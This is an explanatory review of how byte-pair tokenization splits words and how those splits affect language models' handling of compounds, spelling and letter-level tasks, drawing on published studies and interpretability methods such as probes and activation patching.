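# Tokenization and language model behaviour: split words, spelling and counting errors, and whether models detect them

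## How text becomes tokens, and how researchers read a model's internal states

Tokenization splits text into tokens, the units a language model works with. A program called a tokenizer makes the splits and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list, the tokenizer's vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives an average of about four characters per token in English.

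The model receives only token numbers, so it has no direct access to the letters inside a token. *STOCHASTOK* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "book" and "cook", which differ by one letter. OpenAI's model GPT-4o receives these words as tokens 3092 and 171691, and the numbers don't show that the words share three letters. A model has to learn any information about spelling from its training text.

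Many people blame tokenization for the mistakes that language models have made with letters. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025), a written version of a lecture by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, attributes models' trouble with spelling, reversing strings and simple arithmetic to tokenization. But token boundaries might only accompany these errors rather than cause them. A separate question is whether a model detects internally that a word has been split oddly. Answering either question requires distinguishing between the information present somewhere in the model, the information it uses to produce its answer, and the information it can report when asked.

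### Why models use tokens

According to Sims and colleagues, a tokenizer turns text into integers, which a neural network needs, and shortens the sequence, which saves computation. Single-character tokens would also provide integers, but they wouldn't shorten the sequence. Anthropic's tutorial *Tokens* compares three ways to split the sentence "The tokenizer rocks." One token per character gives 20 tokens, one per word gives 4, and a mixture of words and word parts gives 5.

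Using whole words as tokens gives the shortest sequences, but the vocabulary then has to contain every word anyone might type. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, addressed this problem in translation systems, whose vocabularies were typically limited to 30,000 to 50,000 words. Of 100 rare words they examined in their German training text, 56 were compounds and 21 were names. A translator can often work out an unfamiliar compound from its parts, and Sennrich and his colleagues wanted a network to do the same. They adapted byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data compression method from 1994, to split words into smaller units. BPE is now the most common way to build a tokenizer.

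### How byte-pair encoding learns and applies its merges

BPE starts from the smallest units and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair. Karpathy and Turgutlu work through the string "aaabdaaabac". The most frequent pair is "aa", so a new symbol Z replaces it, giving "ZabdZabac". Next "ab" becomes Y, giving "ZYdZYac", and then "ZY" becomes X, giving "XdXac". The string has shrunk from eleven symbols to five, while the vocabulary has grown from four to seven. A real tokenizer repeats this loop tens of thousands of times on a large body of text.

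Training produces an ordered list of merges. To encode new text, the tokenizer breaks it into its smallest units and applies the merges in the order it learned them. In an example from Sennrich and colleagues, a tokenizer trained on "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" splits the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er", as a linguist would.

The procedure does not guarantee this result, because it chooses merges by frequency, regardless of where one part of a word ends and the next begins. Suppose a tokenizer has learned seven merges, in this order: t+h, o+u, h+ou, s+e, hou+se, h+o, ho+t. The last two merges turn "hot" into a single token, and o+u, h+ou, s+e and hou+se do the same for "house". The table shows how the tokenizer handles the two words when a writer joins them, with and without a hyphen.

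| Merge | "hot-house" | "hothouse" |
|---|---|---|
| start | h o t - h o u s e | h o t h o u s e |
| t+h | no change | h o th o u s e |
| o+u | h o t - h ou s e | h o th ou s e |
| h+ou | h o t - hou s e | no change |
| s+e | h o t - hou se | h o th ou se |
| hou+se | h o t - house | no change |
| h+o | ho t - house | ho th ou se |
| ho+t | hot - house | no change |

The tokenizer splits "hot-house" into hot | - | house, but it splits "hothouse" into ho | th | ou | se, even though "hot" and "house" are both in its vocabulary. The merge t+h has the highest priority, so the tokenizer first joins the "t" that ends "hot" to the "h" that begins "house". That leaves no "t" to merge with "ho" and no "h" to merge with "ou". Without "hou", the merge hou+se can't happen either.

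In the toy example, no token crosses the hyphen because no merge includes one. Real tokenizers often make this a rule. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) built their tokenizer from the 256 possible values of a byte, so that it could encode any text. Plain BPE filled the vocabulary with duplicates such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they prohibited merges across character categories, such as between a letter and a punctuation mark. They made an exception for spaces, because letting a space join the word after it compresses text much better. There is no comparable rule for the parts of words. The essay *bpe blues* complains that such a generic method ignores common English word structure, although GPT-2's tokenizer was intended only for English.

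### Unstable splits

Small changes to how "hothouse" is written change its tokens. Adding a hyphen gives hot | - | house. Capitalizing the first letter gives H | o | th | ou | se, because no merge in the list contains "H". Dropping the second "h" by mistake gives hot | ou | se, so the token "hot" appears in the misspelled word but not in the correctly spelled one. An *unstable split* is a division of a word into tokens that changes in this way when the word gains a space, a capital, a hyphen, an ending or a typing error. By contrast, adding a plural "s" to "house" keeps the original token whole, giving house | s.

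The tokenizer splits the same text the same way every time. It always cuts "hothouse" into ho | th | ou | se, though it may split variants of the word differently. An identically worded question therefore reaches the model as the same tokens each time. If a chatbot answers it differently, the variation comes from the random choice among likely next tokens when the model writes.

Unstable splits are common in working systems. Land and Meister (2026) report in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* that cl100k, an OpenAI tokenizer, keeps the word "together" as a single token when a space precedes it but splits it into to | gether when none does. They counted 5,178 words that cl100k keeps whole in one of these two forms and splits in the other, usually into two pieces. Capitalization raises the number of forms to six, because a word can be in lower case, start with a capital or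 be in full capitals, each with or without a space in front. Each form that the tokenizer stores whole is a separate vocabulary entry, and the model has to learn the meaning of each entry separately.

Land and Meister also tested whether the duplication makes models worse at predicting text. They trained small models on text with an explicit marker at the edges of every word, so that "together" looks the same wherever it appears. English and Russian models predicted text slightly better, by less than two percent on the usual measure, while Korean models showed no significant change. The duplication therefore does some harm, though not much at this scale. Their scheme draws on attempts to reverse-engineer the tokenizer of Anthropic's model Claude, which suggests that companies differ in how much spaces and capitals affect their tokens. Markers at the edges of words would not help with "hothouse",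 because its problem is in the middle of the word.

### Canonical and non-canonical tokenization

The *canonical tokenization* of a text is the token sequence that the tokenizer produces for it. Any other sequence of valid tokens that decodes to the same text is a *non-canonical tokenization*. For "hothouse", the canonical sequence is ho | th | ou | se, and hot | house is non-canonical, even though it splits the word into its two component words.

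A string can have many valid token sequences. With the toy vocabulary (the single letters plus the seven merged tokens), we can count those for "hothouse" by working backwards from the end. There are 4 ways to write "ouse" and 9 ways to write "house". There are 13 ways to write "thouse", 9 that start with the token "t" and 4 that start with "th". "Othouse" also has 13, because its "o" can only be a token by itself. The first token of "hothouse" can be "h", with 13 ways to write the rest, "ho", also with 13, or "hot", with 9. That makes 35 valid sequences, one of which is canonical.

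The number of ways to split a text into tokens grows exponentially with its length. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found 52 ways to split the word "Tokens" using the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2, and more than 10^267 ways to split their paper's abstract.

To check whether a token sequence is canonical, one decodes it to text, runs the tokenizer on that text and compares the result with the original sequence. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this the round-trip test in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*. Their examples from GPT-2 show the hothouse effect in a real vocabulary. The sequence Th | ing decodes to "Thing", but the tokenizer encodes "Thing" as T | hing. BPE follows the order of its merges instead of looking for the longest match, so the first token here is "T" even though the longer "Th" is also in the vocabulary.

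A canonical split therefore need not follow the parts of a word, as ho | th | ou | se shows, and a non-canonical split may. Geh and colleagues found a case where a model gave the split that follows the word's parts a higher probability than the canonical one. The canonical tokenization of "tongueless" for Google's model Gemma ends in the pieces "uel" and "ess". Given the word, Gemma assigned that sequence a probability of 0.474 and the non-canonical tongue | less 0.518. The word was hand-picked, and for most of the text they examined, the canonical sequence held nearly all of the probability, as one would expect of models normally trained only on canonical sequences.

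Non-canonical sequences let experimenters change the tokens without changing the text. The method in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) depends on this, because if the decoded string is identical, any difference in the model's output must come from the tokens. Comparing variants of a word, such as "hothouse" and "HOTHOUSE", is less reliable because capitals change the emphasis as well as the split. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention is Case-Sensitive* that putting a passage in capitals within lower-case text drew more of the model's attention to it, in every language model they tested that does not reason at length before answering. An experimenter with direct access to a model can avoid this problem by bypassing the tokenizer and feeding in the tokens hot | house. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in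 *Broken Tokens?* that models can often still follow such input.

### Reading a model's internal states

Researchers cannot tell from outputs alone whether a model registers an odd split, so they also look at the numbers inside it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of token positions.

An *embedding* is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the model. Each embedding is one row of a large table, found using the token's ID number, and training sets the values in that row. Anthropic gives 4,096 as a common length for the list, and notes that "cat" and "kitten" end up with similar embeddings even if their ID numbers are far apart.

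The embeddings then pass through a stack of *layers*, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 48 in the largest. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the list of numbers already there, as described in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods.

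A *hidden state* is that running list of numbers at one token position and one layer. For ho | th | ou | se, the smallest GPT-2 would compute 48 hidden states, one for each of the four tokens at each of the 12 layers. Attention in these models only reaches backwards, so the states at "ho" can't contain information about the letters that follow, and only the states at "se" can draw on all four tokens.

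A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's hidden states. To test for word length, they might collect the states at the last token of several thousand words, train the probe to predict the number of letters, and then test it on words that were not in the training set. If it succeeds, the hidden states contain information about word length, but the model may not use it. A probe with enough capacity can also memorise its training examples, so careful studies compare its performance with its performance on a control task with randomly assigned labels.

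With a probe, the researcher chooses the property in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) produces a list of candidates instead. It is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state x as a sum of a few *features*, which are directions in the space of hidden states, drawn from a list typically 16 to 128 times as long as x itself. Its training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt state, a holds the strength of each feature, and λ sets how heavily the training penalises using many features at once. Zhang and colleagues describe a study that ranked features by their activity around words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", and in this way found some that track uncertainty in a model's reasoning. The rebuilt state is only an approximation, so an SAE can miss something the model relies on.

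The *logit lens* converts a middle layer's hidden state into scores for the next token, as a transformer normally does only with its final hidden state. This shows which tokens already score highly at that layer. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) apply it to a prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower. At layer 20, "France" ranks first and "Paris" third in the scores from the hidden state at "Tower". They warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first in a middle layer, and that information the model depends on may never appear as a high-ranking token.

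*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. Researchers run the model on two similar prompts, copy a hidden state from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 state at "Tower" into a run on the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model had predicted "Rome", and after the patch it predicted "Paris". That state was enough to change the answer, even though "Paris" ranked only third on the logit lens. If the answer had stayed the same, the information that mattered would have been elsewhere, so researchers usually repeat the patch over many layers and positions.

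The kind of model also matters. A *base model* has learned only to continue text. Given "How many letters are in hothouse?", it may well continue with more quiz questions. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model trained further on requests and responses, and it will normally try to answer. Researchers can also ask it how the tokenizer split its input. If it answers incorrectly, a probe may still find the correct split in its hidden states for that input.

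## Compounds and other words split in inconsistent places

A tokenizer that chooses merges by frequency can split a compound almost anywhere, as the toy tokenizer did with "hothouse". Several studies have found that language models make more errors on words with awkward splits, but the splits may not cause the errors. BPE tends to give frequent words their own tokens, so words split into several tokens are usually rarer, and models have seen less text containing them. Experimenters who change a word's tokens by rewriting the word also change its spelling, and sometimes its meaning. A correlation between splits and errors therefore doesn't show whether the split, the word's rarity or the changed spelling caused the errors.

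### Separating a compound into its parts

Minixhofer, Pfeiffer and Vulić (2023), in *CompoundPiece*, tested whether models can separate compounds into their parts. They took 255,000 words in 56 languages from Wiktionary, including non-compounds, which a model should leave whole. The task has two versions. In segmentation, the model keeps the spelling, so "bridesmaid" becomes "brides + maid". In normalization, it restores the base form of each part, giving "bride + maid".

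They called a compound *easy* for a given tokenizer if every boundary between its parts is also a token boundary, and *hard* otherwise. For the tokenizer of Google's T5 models, "spellbinding" is easy, because spell | bind | ing has a boundary after "spell". "Windsurfing" is hard, because its first token, "winds", includes the "s" of "surfing". A word can be easy for one tokenizer and hard for another. An English tokenizer the team trained splits "tugboat" into tug | boat, while a similar one trained on all 56 languages produces tu | gbo | at, apparently because those pieces entered its vocabulary from other languages.

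The team prompted four instruction-tuned models that share the T5 tokenizer and have 770 million to 20 billion parameters, giving them up to 16 worked examples. Every model scored below 3 percent on hard compounds. They scored higher on easy compounds, but apparently no higher than about 20 percent, where the chart's scale ends. The largest model did worse than the one with 11 billion parameters. These models are small and old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the gap between easy and hard compounds still needs an explanation.

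Part of the difficulty comes from the task. With an easy compound, the model can copy its input tokens and insert a separator. With "windsurfing", it has to replace "winds" with "wind" and move the "s" to the next part. This requires information about the letters inside a token, so a model could represent the meaning of "windsurfing" correctly and still fail to split it correctly.

Training also removed much of the difficulty caused by splits across the parts of a word. Minixhofer and colleagues trained several models first to restore missing hyphens in words from the web, and then to separate labelled compounds. After this training, one of them, the multilingual mT5, segmented 84.1 percent of Polish compounds correctly. Its tokenizer makes 45.7 percent of Polish compounds hard, so even if it got every easy one right, it must also have got about two thirds of the hard ones right. ByT5, a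 related model that reads single bytes and therefore has no hard compounds, reached 91.2 percent after the same training.

They also changed the tokenizer, dividing compounds into their parts while building its vocabulary so that fewer tokens would span two parts. This cut the share of hard compounds from 27.1 to 9.7 percent in single-language tokenizers, and from 23.2 to 16.5 percent in a tokenizer for all 56 languages. They then trained two T5 models that were identical except that one used the new multilingual tokenizer and the other a standard one. The new tokenizer raised accuracy on normalization from 58.4 to 63.9 percent, but accuracy on segmentation only from 74.6 to 75.3 percent.

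### Compounds in ordinary questions

Few users ask a chatbot to split a compound, so it matters more whether compounds interfere with other tasks. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each. The models had the same architecture, training data and starting values but used different tokenizers, taken from existing models including GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and ByT5. The researchers tested each model on easy multiple-choice questions, such as how many days are in a week, and on versions of these questions that native speakers had altered in realistic ways.

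Their robustness score is the relative drop in accuracy:

(accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on original questions

A model that falls from 90 to 81 percent scores 0.10. Lower scores are better, and a negative score means that the model did better on the altered questions. The table gives the results for several kinds of alteration. A derivation adds an ending to make a new word, such as "teacher" from "teach", and an inflection changes a word's grammatical form.

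| Alteration | Average of 14 models | Byte-level model | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| English compounds | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.07 to 0.19 |
| English contractions | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.36 |
| English inflections | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 to 0.25 |
| Turkish derivations | 0.04 | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.18 |
| Turkish inflections | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.09 to 0.18 |
| English spelling errors | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.06 to 0.24 |

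Bad splits reduced the models' performance less on Turkish derivations and inflections than on English compounds or contractions, even though Turkish builds long words out of many endings.

The byte-level model is the most informative case. It reads English one letter at a time, so no token can cross the boundary between two parts of a compound. If such tokens were the main reason that compounds cause errors, this model should lose much less accuracy than the others. It lost slightly more than average. Most of the loss on compounds therefore probably has another cause, such as less familiar wording. The benchmark is able to detect an advantage for bytes, because on English spelling errors the byte-level model had the smallest loss of all 14. (On random typing errors, which the benchmark scores separately, it was again no better than average.)

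This doesn't entirely rule out the tokenizer as a cause. A byte-level model has to assemble every word from its letters, and that extra work could cancel out the benefit of never having a misplaced boundary. The byte-level model was also trained on less text. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, which is 100 gigabytes for the byte-level model and up to 477 for the others. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on equal amounts of text, the differences in robustness remained, so the amount of text is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

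### Changes in spelling

The contractions caused the largest loss in the table, even though tokenizers often split them neatly. When "Google is" becomes "Google's", seven of the tokenizers produce Google | 's, which keeps the name whole and separates the ending. Broken words are therefore unlikely to explain the errors on text like this. The models may have seen fewer sentences with the contracted form in that position.

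A change in spelling can also cause an error without splitting a word. When the question about the number of days in a week contained "weak" instead of "week", six of the 14 models got it wrong. Both words are single tokens, and the models were responding to a different word.

Some misspellings improve the split. The Turkish word "saatteki", from "saat" (hour), means roughly "in the hour". The tokenizers of BLOOM and Gemma 2 split it into sa | atte | ki, which breaks up the root. A common error, "saatdeki", gives saat | de | ki, in which every token is a meaningful part of the word. On Turkish grammatical errors as a group, the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer had the largest loss of all 14 models, at 0.29, and the one with BLOOM's lost 0.21, against an average of 0.13. Errors like "saatdeki" should do these two models little harm if the quality of the split decides the outcome, but the group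 includes other kinds of error, so these figures don't show how either model handled that word.

### Rare words and tokenization penalties

Without changing any spelling, researchers can check whether models make more errors on inputs that happen to contain badly split words. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) does this with four formulas, each of which penalizes any word split into two or more tokens and gives a word kept whole a penalty of zero.

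The name "Helsinki" shows how the formulas work. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini receives it as Hels | ink | i, so the number of tokens, k, is 3. The values below come from a question about which country Helsinki is in.

| Penalty | Formula | "Helsinki" |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | (1/k) Σ A(tᵢ) | 0.597 |
| Under-training | (1/k) Σ cos(tᵢ, u) | 0.341 |
| Pairwise distance | (1/(k−1)) Σ [1 − cos(tᵢ, tᵢ₊₁)] | 0.957 |
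| Contextual | (w/k) Σ [1 − P(tᵢ given the text before it)] | 0.404 |

The first three formulas use the model's embeddings. A(tᵢ) measures how unusual a token's embedding is within the vocabulary, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the three tokens of "Helsinki" average 0.597. The vector u is the average embedding of vocabulary tokens that never appeared in training, so a high similarity to u suggests that a token rarely appeared in training. The pairwise formula compares neighbouring tokens, "Hels" with "ink" and "ink" with "i". Their average distance of 0.957 means the neighbours' embeddings are almost unrelated.

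The contextual penalty uses the probability the model assigns to each token given the preceding text. The weight w is 2 for verbs, common nouns, adjectives and adverbs, and 1 for other words. "Helsinki" is a proper noun, so w is 1, and a penalty of 0.404 means its three tokens had an average probability of 0.596.

This last formula doesn't separate the effect of the split from the predictability of the word. If a model has rarely seen a word, the word's tokens will tend to have low probabilities wherever the tokenizer cuts it. Pawar and colleagues contrast the Helsinki question, which all four of their models answered correctly, with one about the Raysko Praskalo waterfall in Bulgaria, which all four got wrong. But the waterfall is far more obscure than the capital of Finland, and the models might have failed even if their tokenizers had stored its name whole. Phi's contextual penalty of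 1.72 for the second question probably comes from the word "waterfall" rather than the name, since only a word with a weight of 2 can score above 1 and "waterfall" is the obvious candidate. Phi's tokenizer splits it into water | fall, exactly between its two parts.

To test for a general pattern, the team ran the four models on seven tasks. For each of the 28 combinations, they compared the penalties of inputs the model answered incorrectly with those of inputs it answered correctly. The contextual penalty worked best. It was significantly larger for incorrect answers in 17 of the 28 combinations, whether they used the highest penalty in each input or the average of the three highest. They used Student's t-test at the 5 percent level, which would produce one or two such results by chance. The Mann–Whitney test, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, gave 16 combinations for the highest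 penalty and 18 for the average.

Simply counting the split words in each input gave a significant result in 12 combinations, but the relationship was sometimes reversed. The geography questions that Meta's Llama 3 answered correctly contained more split words than those it got wrong (p = 0.998 in a test for more split words among the errors).

The team also found cases where replacing one word corrected the answer. They gave Phi the premise that ostriches put their heads into the sand to avoid the wind, and asked whether it follows that ostriches "bury" their heads in the sand. Phi answered no. When they replaced "bury", which its tokenizer splits into b | ury, with the single token "hide", Phi answered yes. But "hide" also fits a premise about avoiding the wind better, so the change in meaning could explain the new answer. "Ostriches" was split into four pieces, O | str | ich | es, in both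 versions.

They suggest similar substitutions for future work, such as "ordinary" for "unexceptional", which Mistral's tokenizer splits into une | x | ception | al. "Ordinary" is both a single token and a more common word, so a better answer after this substitution wouldn't show which difference mattered. Pawar and colleagues claim only a correlation, and describe bad tokenization as a weak cause of errors.

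Badly split words may differ from others in their origin as well as their frequency. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) compares token boundaries with syllable boundaries. Words whose token and syllable boundaries disagree tend to have more related entries in a database of loanwords and cognates (words in different languages with a common origin). The paper suggests that this is because such words contain letter sequences that are uncommon in the tokenizer's training text. These words may then be difficult for a model because their spelling and pronunciation follow unusual patterns, which may also cause the bad splits.

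### Misaligned tokens in words of similar frequency

Comparing equally common, normally written words gives better evidence that the split itself matters. In *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, Haslett (2025) did this for suffixes in 12 European languages. He gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 groups of five words, matched for frequency range, length, part of speech and number of tokens, and asked which word was not like the other four. One English group was "fermenting", "professing", "captioning", "enveloping" and "whimpering". All five end in the suffix "-ing", but GPT-4's tokenizer ends the first four with the token "ing" and the last with "pering".

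Because all five words have the same suffix, a model should choose the last one about a fifth of the time if token boundaries don't affect its choice. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose the word with the misaligned token 34 percent of the time, and Llama 3.1 chose it 26 percent of the time. When Haslett replaced that word with one whose final token matched the others, all three models chose the replacement about 20 percent of the time. When the replacement had a different suffix, GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose it more than 90 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 about 60 percent. The models' choices therefore depended mainly on real suffixes, but also on where the token boundary fell. The effect of the token boundary was significant in English for all three models, but not in every language.

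A similar test was possible inside single Chinese characters. Most Chinese characters contain a *semantic radical*, a component that often hints at the meaning. The character for "camel", for example, contains the radical for "horse". Computers usually store a Chinese character as three bytes, and the standard encoding groups characters by radical, so characters with the same radical often begin with the same two bytes. When a tokenizer splits a character, the first token therefore often indicates the radical, but is sometimes misleading. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, the character for "camel" begins with the same token as a character for "tailbone", whose radical is "bone".

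Haslett asked the models whether pairs of characters had the same radical, choosing characters of similar frequency across conditions. Sharing a first token raised the probability of a "yes" by 22 percentage points for GPT-4, 43 for Llama 3.1 and 54 for GPT-4o, after adjusting for whether the radicals matched and how similar the characters' meanings were. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were more likely to say "yes" to pairs that shared only a token than to pairs that shared only a radical.

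A question about radicals might encourage a model to rely on the tokens, so in another experiment Haslett asked the models only to rate how similar the characters were in meaning, from 1 to 5. A shared first token still raised the ratings, by 0.59 for GPT-4, 0.26 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Llama 3.1.

GPT-4 was worse at recognizing that two characters shared a radical when each character was a single token. It gave the correct "yes" an average probability of 0.22 in that case, compared with 0.99 when each character was split into three single-byte tokens. The single-token characters were more common on average, so if rarity were the cause, GPT-4 would have done better on them. The bytes partly indicate the radical, and the model has access to them only when the character is split.

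These experiments used isolated words and characters, and Haslett expects misleading tokens to matter less in sentences, where context helps establish the meaning. He also leaves open whether the model uses the individual tokens each time it reads a word, or learned a slightly distorted meaning during training and retrieves that meaning as a whole.

Misaligned boundaries can cause a different problem when a prompt ends at the end of a word but in the middle of what would normally be a token. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, found that up to 25 percent of word boundaries in Chinese don't line up with token boundaries, and that languages with many compounds have a similar problem. A prompt that stops at one of these points has a different token sequence from the one it would have inside the full text. This distorted the models' predictions for what came next,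 even when the words were common and correctly spelled, and larger models often did worse.

### Tokens that carry meaning without being morphemes

A token that doesn't match a *morpheme*, the smallest meaningful part of a word, can still be useful. The GPT tokenizers split "encodings" into enc | odings, which cuts through "code", but "encodified" and "encodification" also start with the token "enc". A model could learn from this shared token that the words are related.

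Haslett and Cai (2025), in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, tested how common this is in 41 languages, using the tokenizers of GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They compared pairs of words that share a token, such as "baton" and "bathe", with pairs that share a string of letters of similar length, such as "baton" and "glutton", and with random pairs. They measured similarity in meaning with older word embeddings, which place words close together if they appear in similar contexts.

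On average, words that shared a token were closer in meaning than the words in either comparison group. This was true even of words with no morpheme in common. When two words shared both a token and a morpheme, the token and the morpheme were the same string only 42 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 21 percent for GPT-2. Byte-pair encoding therefore produces many meaningful tokens that would count as bad splits if they were judged against morphemes. For GPT-2, only languages written in the Latin alphabet had tokens that were more informative than other strings of the same length, but for GPT-4o most of the 41 languages did.

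These measurements show that tokens contain information about meaning, but not that models use it. Haslett and Cai looked for a link between informative tokens and GPT-4's scores on a knowledge test in different languages, and found only suggestive evidence. Afrikaans, for example, has informative tokens and a high score despite making up very little of the web, but it's also closely related to English. Their results are compatible with Haslett's experiments on suffixes and radicals, because a token can be a good guide to meaning across thousands of words and still mislead a model about a particular word, such as "whimpering".

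This may be one reason why studies of whole languages find only a weak link between good splits and good performance. *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (2025) reports that agreement between tokens and morphemes explains little of the variation in model performance, even after accounting for model size and the amount of training data, though it doesn't treat the result as conclusive. Such scores can also miss many boundaries. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) criticises checking only whether a tokenizer separates a word's stem from its suffix. In almost every language it examined, tokenizers missed boundaries between suffixes much more often than the boundary after the stem, so a tokenizer can score well on the usual check and still split long words badly.

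## Spelling a token out letter by letter

A word that is a single token can't be split in the wrong place, but its token number doesn't show which letters the word contains. GPT-4 had this problem with Chinese characters, and it recognized shared radicals far better when its tokenizer split the characters into bytes. Language models can still spell many single-token words. To spell "there", a model receives one number and has to write five letters in order, which it can only have learned to do from its training text.

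### How a model can learn letters it never receives

Some text on the web spells words out. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette and colleagues, 2022) suggests that models could learn spelling from pronunciation guides, alphabetical lists, typing errors and words written with dashes or spaces between the letters. In "h-o-t", each letter is a separate token. If the token "hot" appears nearby, a model can learn to associate it with those three letters.

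A model may also learn about spelling because the same word can be split in different ways. *What do tokens know about their characters* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022) gives the example of "dictionary", which GPT tokenizers keep whole after a space but split into d | ictionary without one. The plural after a space becomes diction | aries, and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes d | icion | ary. All these sequences appear in similar contexts, so a model predicts text better if it treats them as related. It could learn each relationship separately, but learning which letters the tokens contain would cover all of them, including splits that never occurred in training. Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that a long word like "dictionary", with its variants and misspellings, has over 200 tokenizations in one sixth of the Pile, a large collection of training text.

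They tested this idea by training simple word embeddings on text with more varied splits. "Schematics", normally sche | mat | ics, might become schema | tics. They then trained a probe to predict whether a token contained a given letter, and scored it with F1, which accounts for both missed letters and false alarms. Guessing scores about 50, and the standard splits gave 63.2. Varying the split of 5 percent of words raised the score to 66.0, while varying half of them lowered it to 62.3, probably because each token then appeared too rarely in the small training set. The gain is modest, and these embeddings are much simpler than a transformer.

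Grammar also provides clues to a token's spelling. About 12 percent of English words contain a "y", but 85 percent of adverbs do, so a model that represents a token as an adverb can make a good guess that it contains a "y". Probes given only grammatical information scored 61.2 at best, well below those given the embeddings of large models.

Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, separated several of these influences by training small GPT-style models on altered text. For models trained on ordinary web text, a letter probe was right 66.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Replacing every token with a fixed random string kept the grammar but broke the link between spelling and meaning, and accuracy fell to 53.8 percent.

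Sato and Sasano also replaced every letter in the text at random, which should have left nothing to learn about spelling. The probe still reached 58.2 percent when the model used BPE, but was at chance when the tokens were whole words. The extra information came from the merge rules. In the toy tokenizer for "hothouse", for example, the first merge is t+h, so within a word a token ending in "t" never comes directly before a token beginning with "h". A model could learn which tokens never occur side by side, and this pattern depends on their letters. To check this, they built a tokenizer with tokens of up to three letters and a merge order they controlled. The probe reached 62.4 percent on random text, and fell to 50.1 percent when they destroyed the pattern by swapping the tokens for random ones of the same length.

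English spelling conventions had a larger effect. Sato and Sasano trained another model on ordinary text cut into three-letter pieces, so "enterprise" became ent | erp | ris | e. The probe performed at chance on tokens that begin a word but was 80.3 percent accurate on later tokens, because the preceding letters limit which letters can follow. These were small models trained only on English, and larger models may rely on a different mixture of clues.

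### Early probes of token embeddings

In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) trained a small network to write out a token's letters from its embedding alone. After training on 32,000 tokens, it correctly spelled 32.9 percent of unseen tokens from GPT-2 Medium and 31.8 percent from RoBERTa-Large, a model of similar size that learned by filling in missing words. It spelled none correctly when given random vectors instead of embeddings.

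Some of this success came from related words. A network that has learned to spell "diver" can more easily spell "diving" if the two embeddings are similar. When Itzhak and Levy removed related words from the training set, accuracy fell to 16.5 percent for GPT-2 and 17.7 percent for RoBERTa.

Kaushal and Mahowald tested an easier task, predicting whether a token contains a given letter, and reported an average F1 of 93.7 for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Sato and Sasano note that this seems to be the score for the letter "z" alone. Longer tokens are also more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can do fairly well by estimating length. Sato and Sasano included all letters and matched token lengths, and measured 84.0 percent accuracy for GPT-J and 75.5 percent for GPT-2. The embeddings therefore contain a lot of information about letters, though less than the original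 result implied.

It is less clear whether more spelling information would help a model with ordinary text. Itzhak and Levy trained a model whose starting embeddings contained the spelling of every token, but within 1,000 steps it predicted missing words no better than a model with random starting embeddings. However, *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports consistent improvements across model sizes from its own way of adding letters to embeddings, even on benchmarks with little obvious connection to spelling.

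### Spelling a word and editing it

*CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tests whether a model that can spell a word can also edit its letters. It has 14 tasks. Two are spelling tasks, in which the model either writes a word with spaces between its letters or joins spaced letters into a word. The others come in matching pairs, with one task about the letters of a word and one about whole words. The table shows four of the pairs, using examples from Sims and colleagues.

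| Task | Letters | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Is there a "c" in "there"? (No) | Is there "the" in "the sky is blue"? (Yes) |
| Similarity | Is "glad" or "apply" closer in spelling to "happy"? (apply) | Is "glad" or "apply" closer in meaning to "happy"? (glad) |
| Insertion | Put a "b" after each "e" in "there" (thebreb) | Put an "is" after each "the" in "the sky is blue" (the is sky is blue) |
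| Deletion | Delete every "e" in "there" (thr) | Delete every "the" in "the sky is blue" (sky is blue) |

The remaining pairs ask the model to substitute or swap letters or words. Most of the letter tasks used the 1,000 most common English words of at least three letters, which most tokenizers encode as single tokens. Each prompt included four worked examples.

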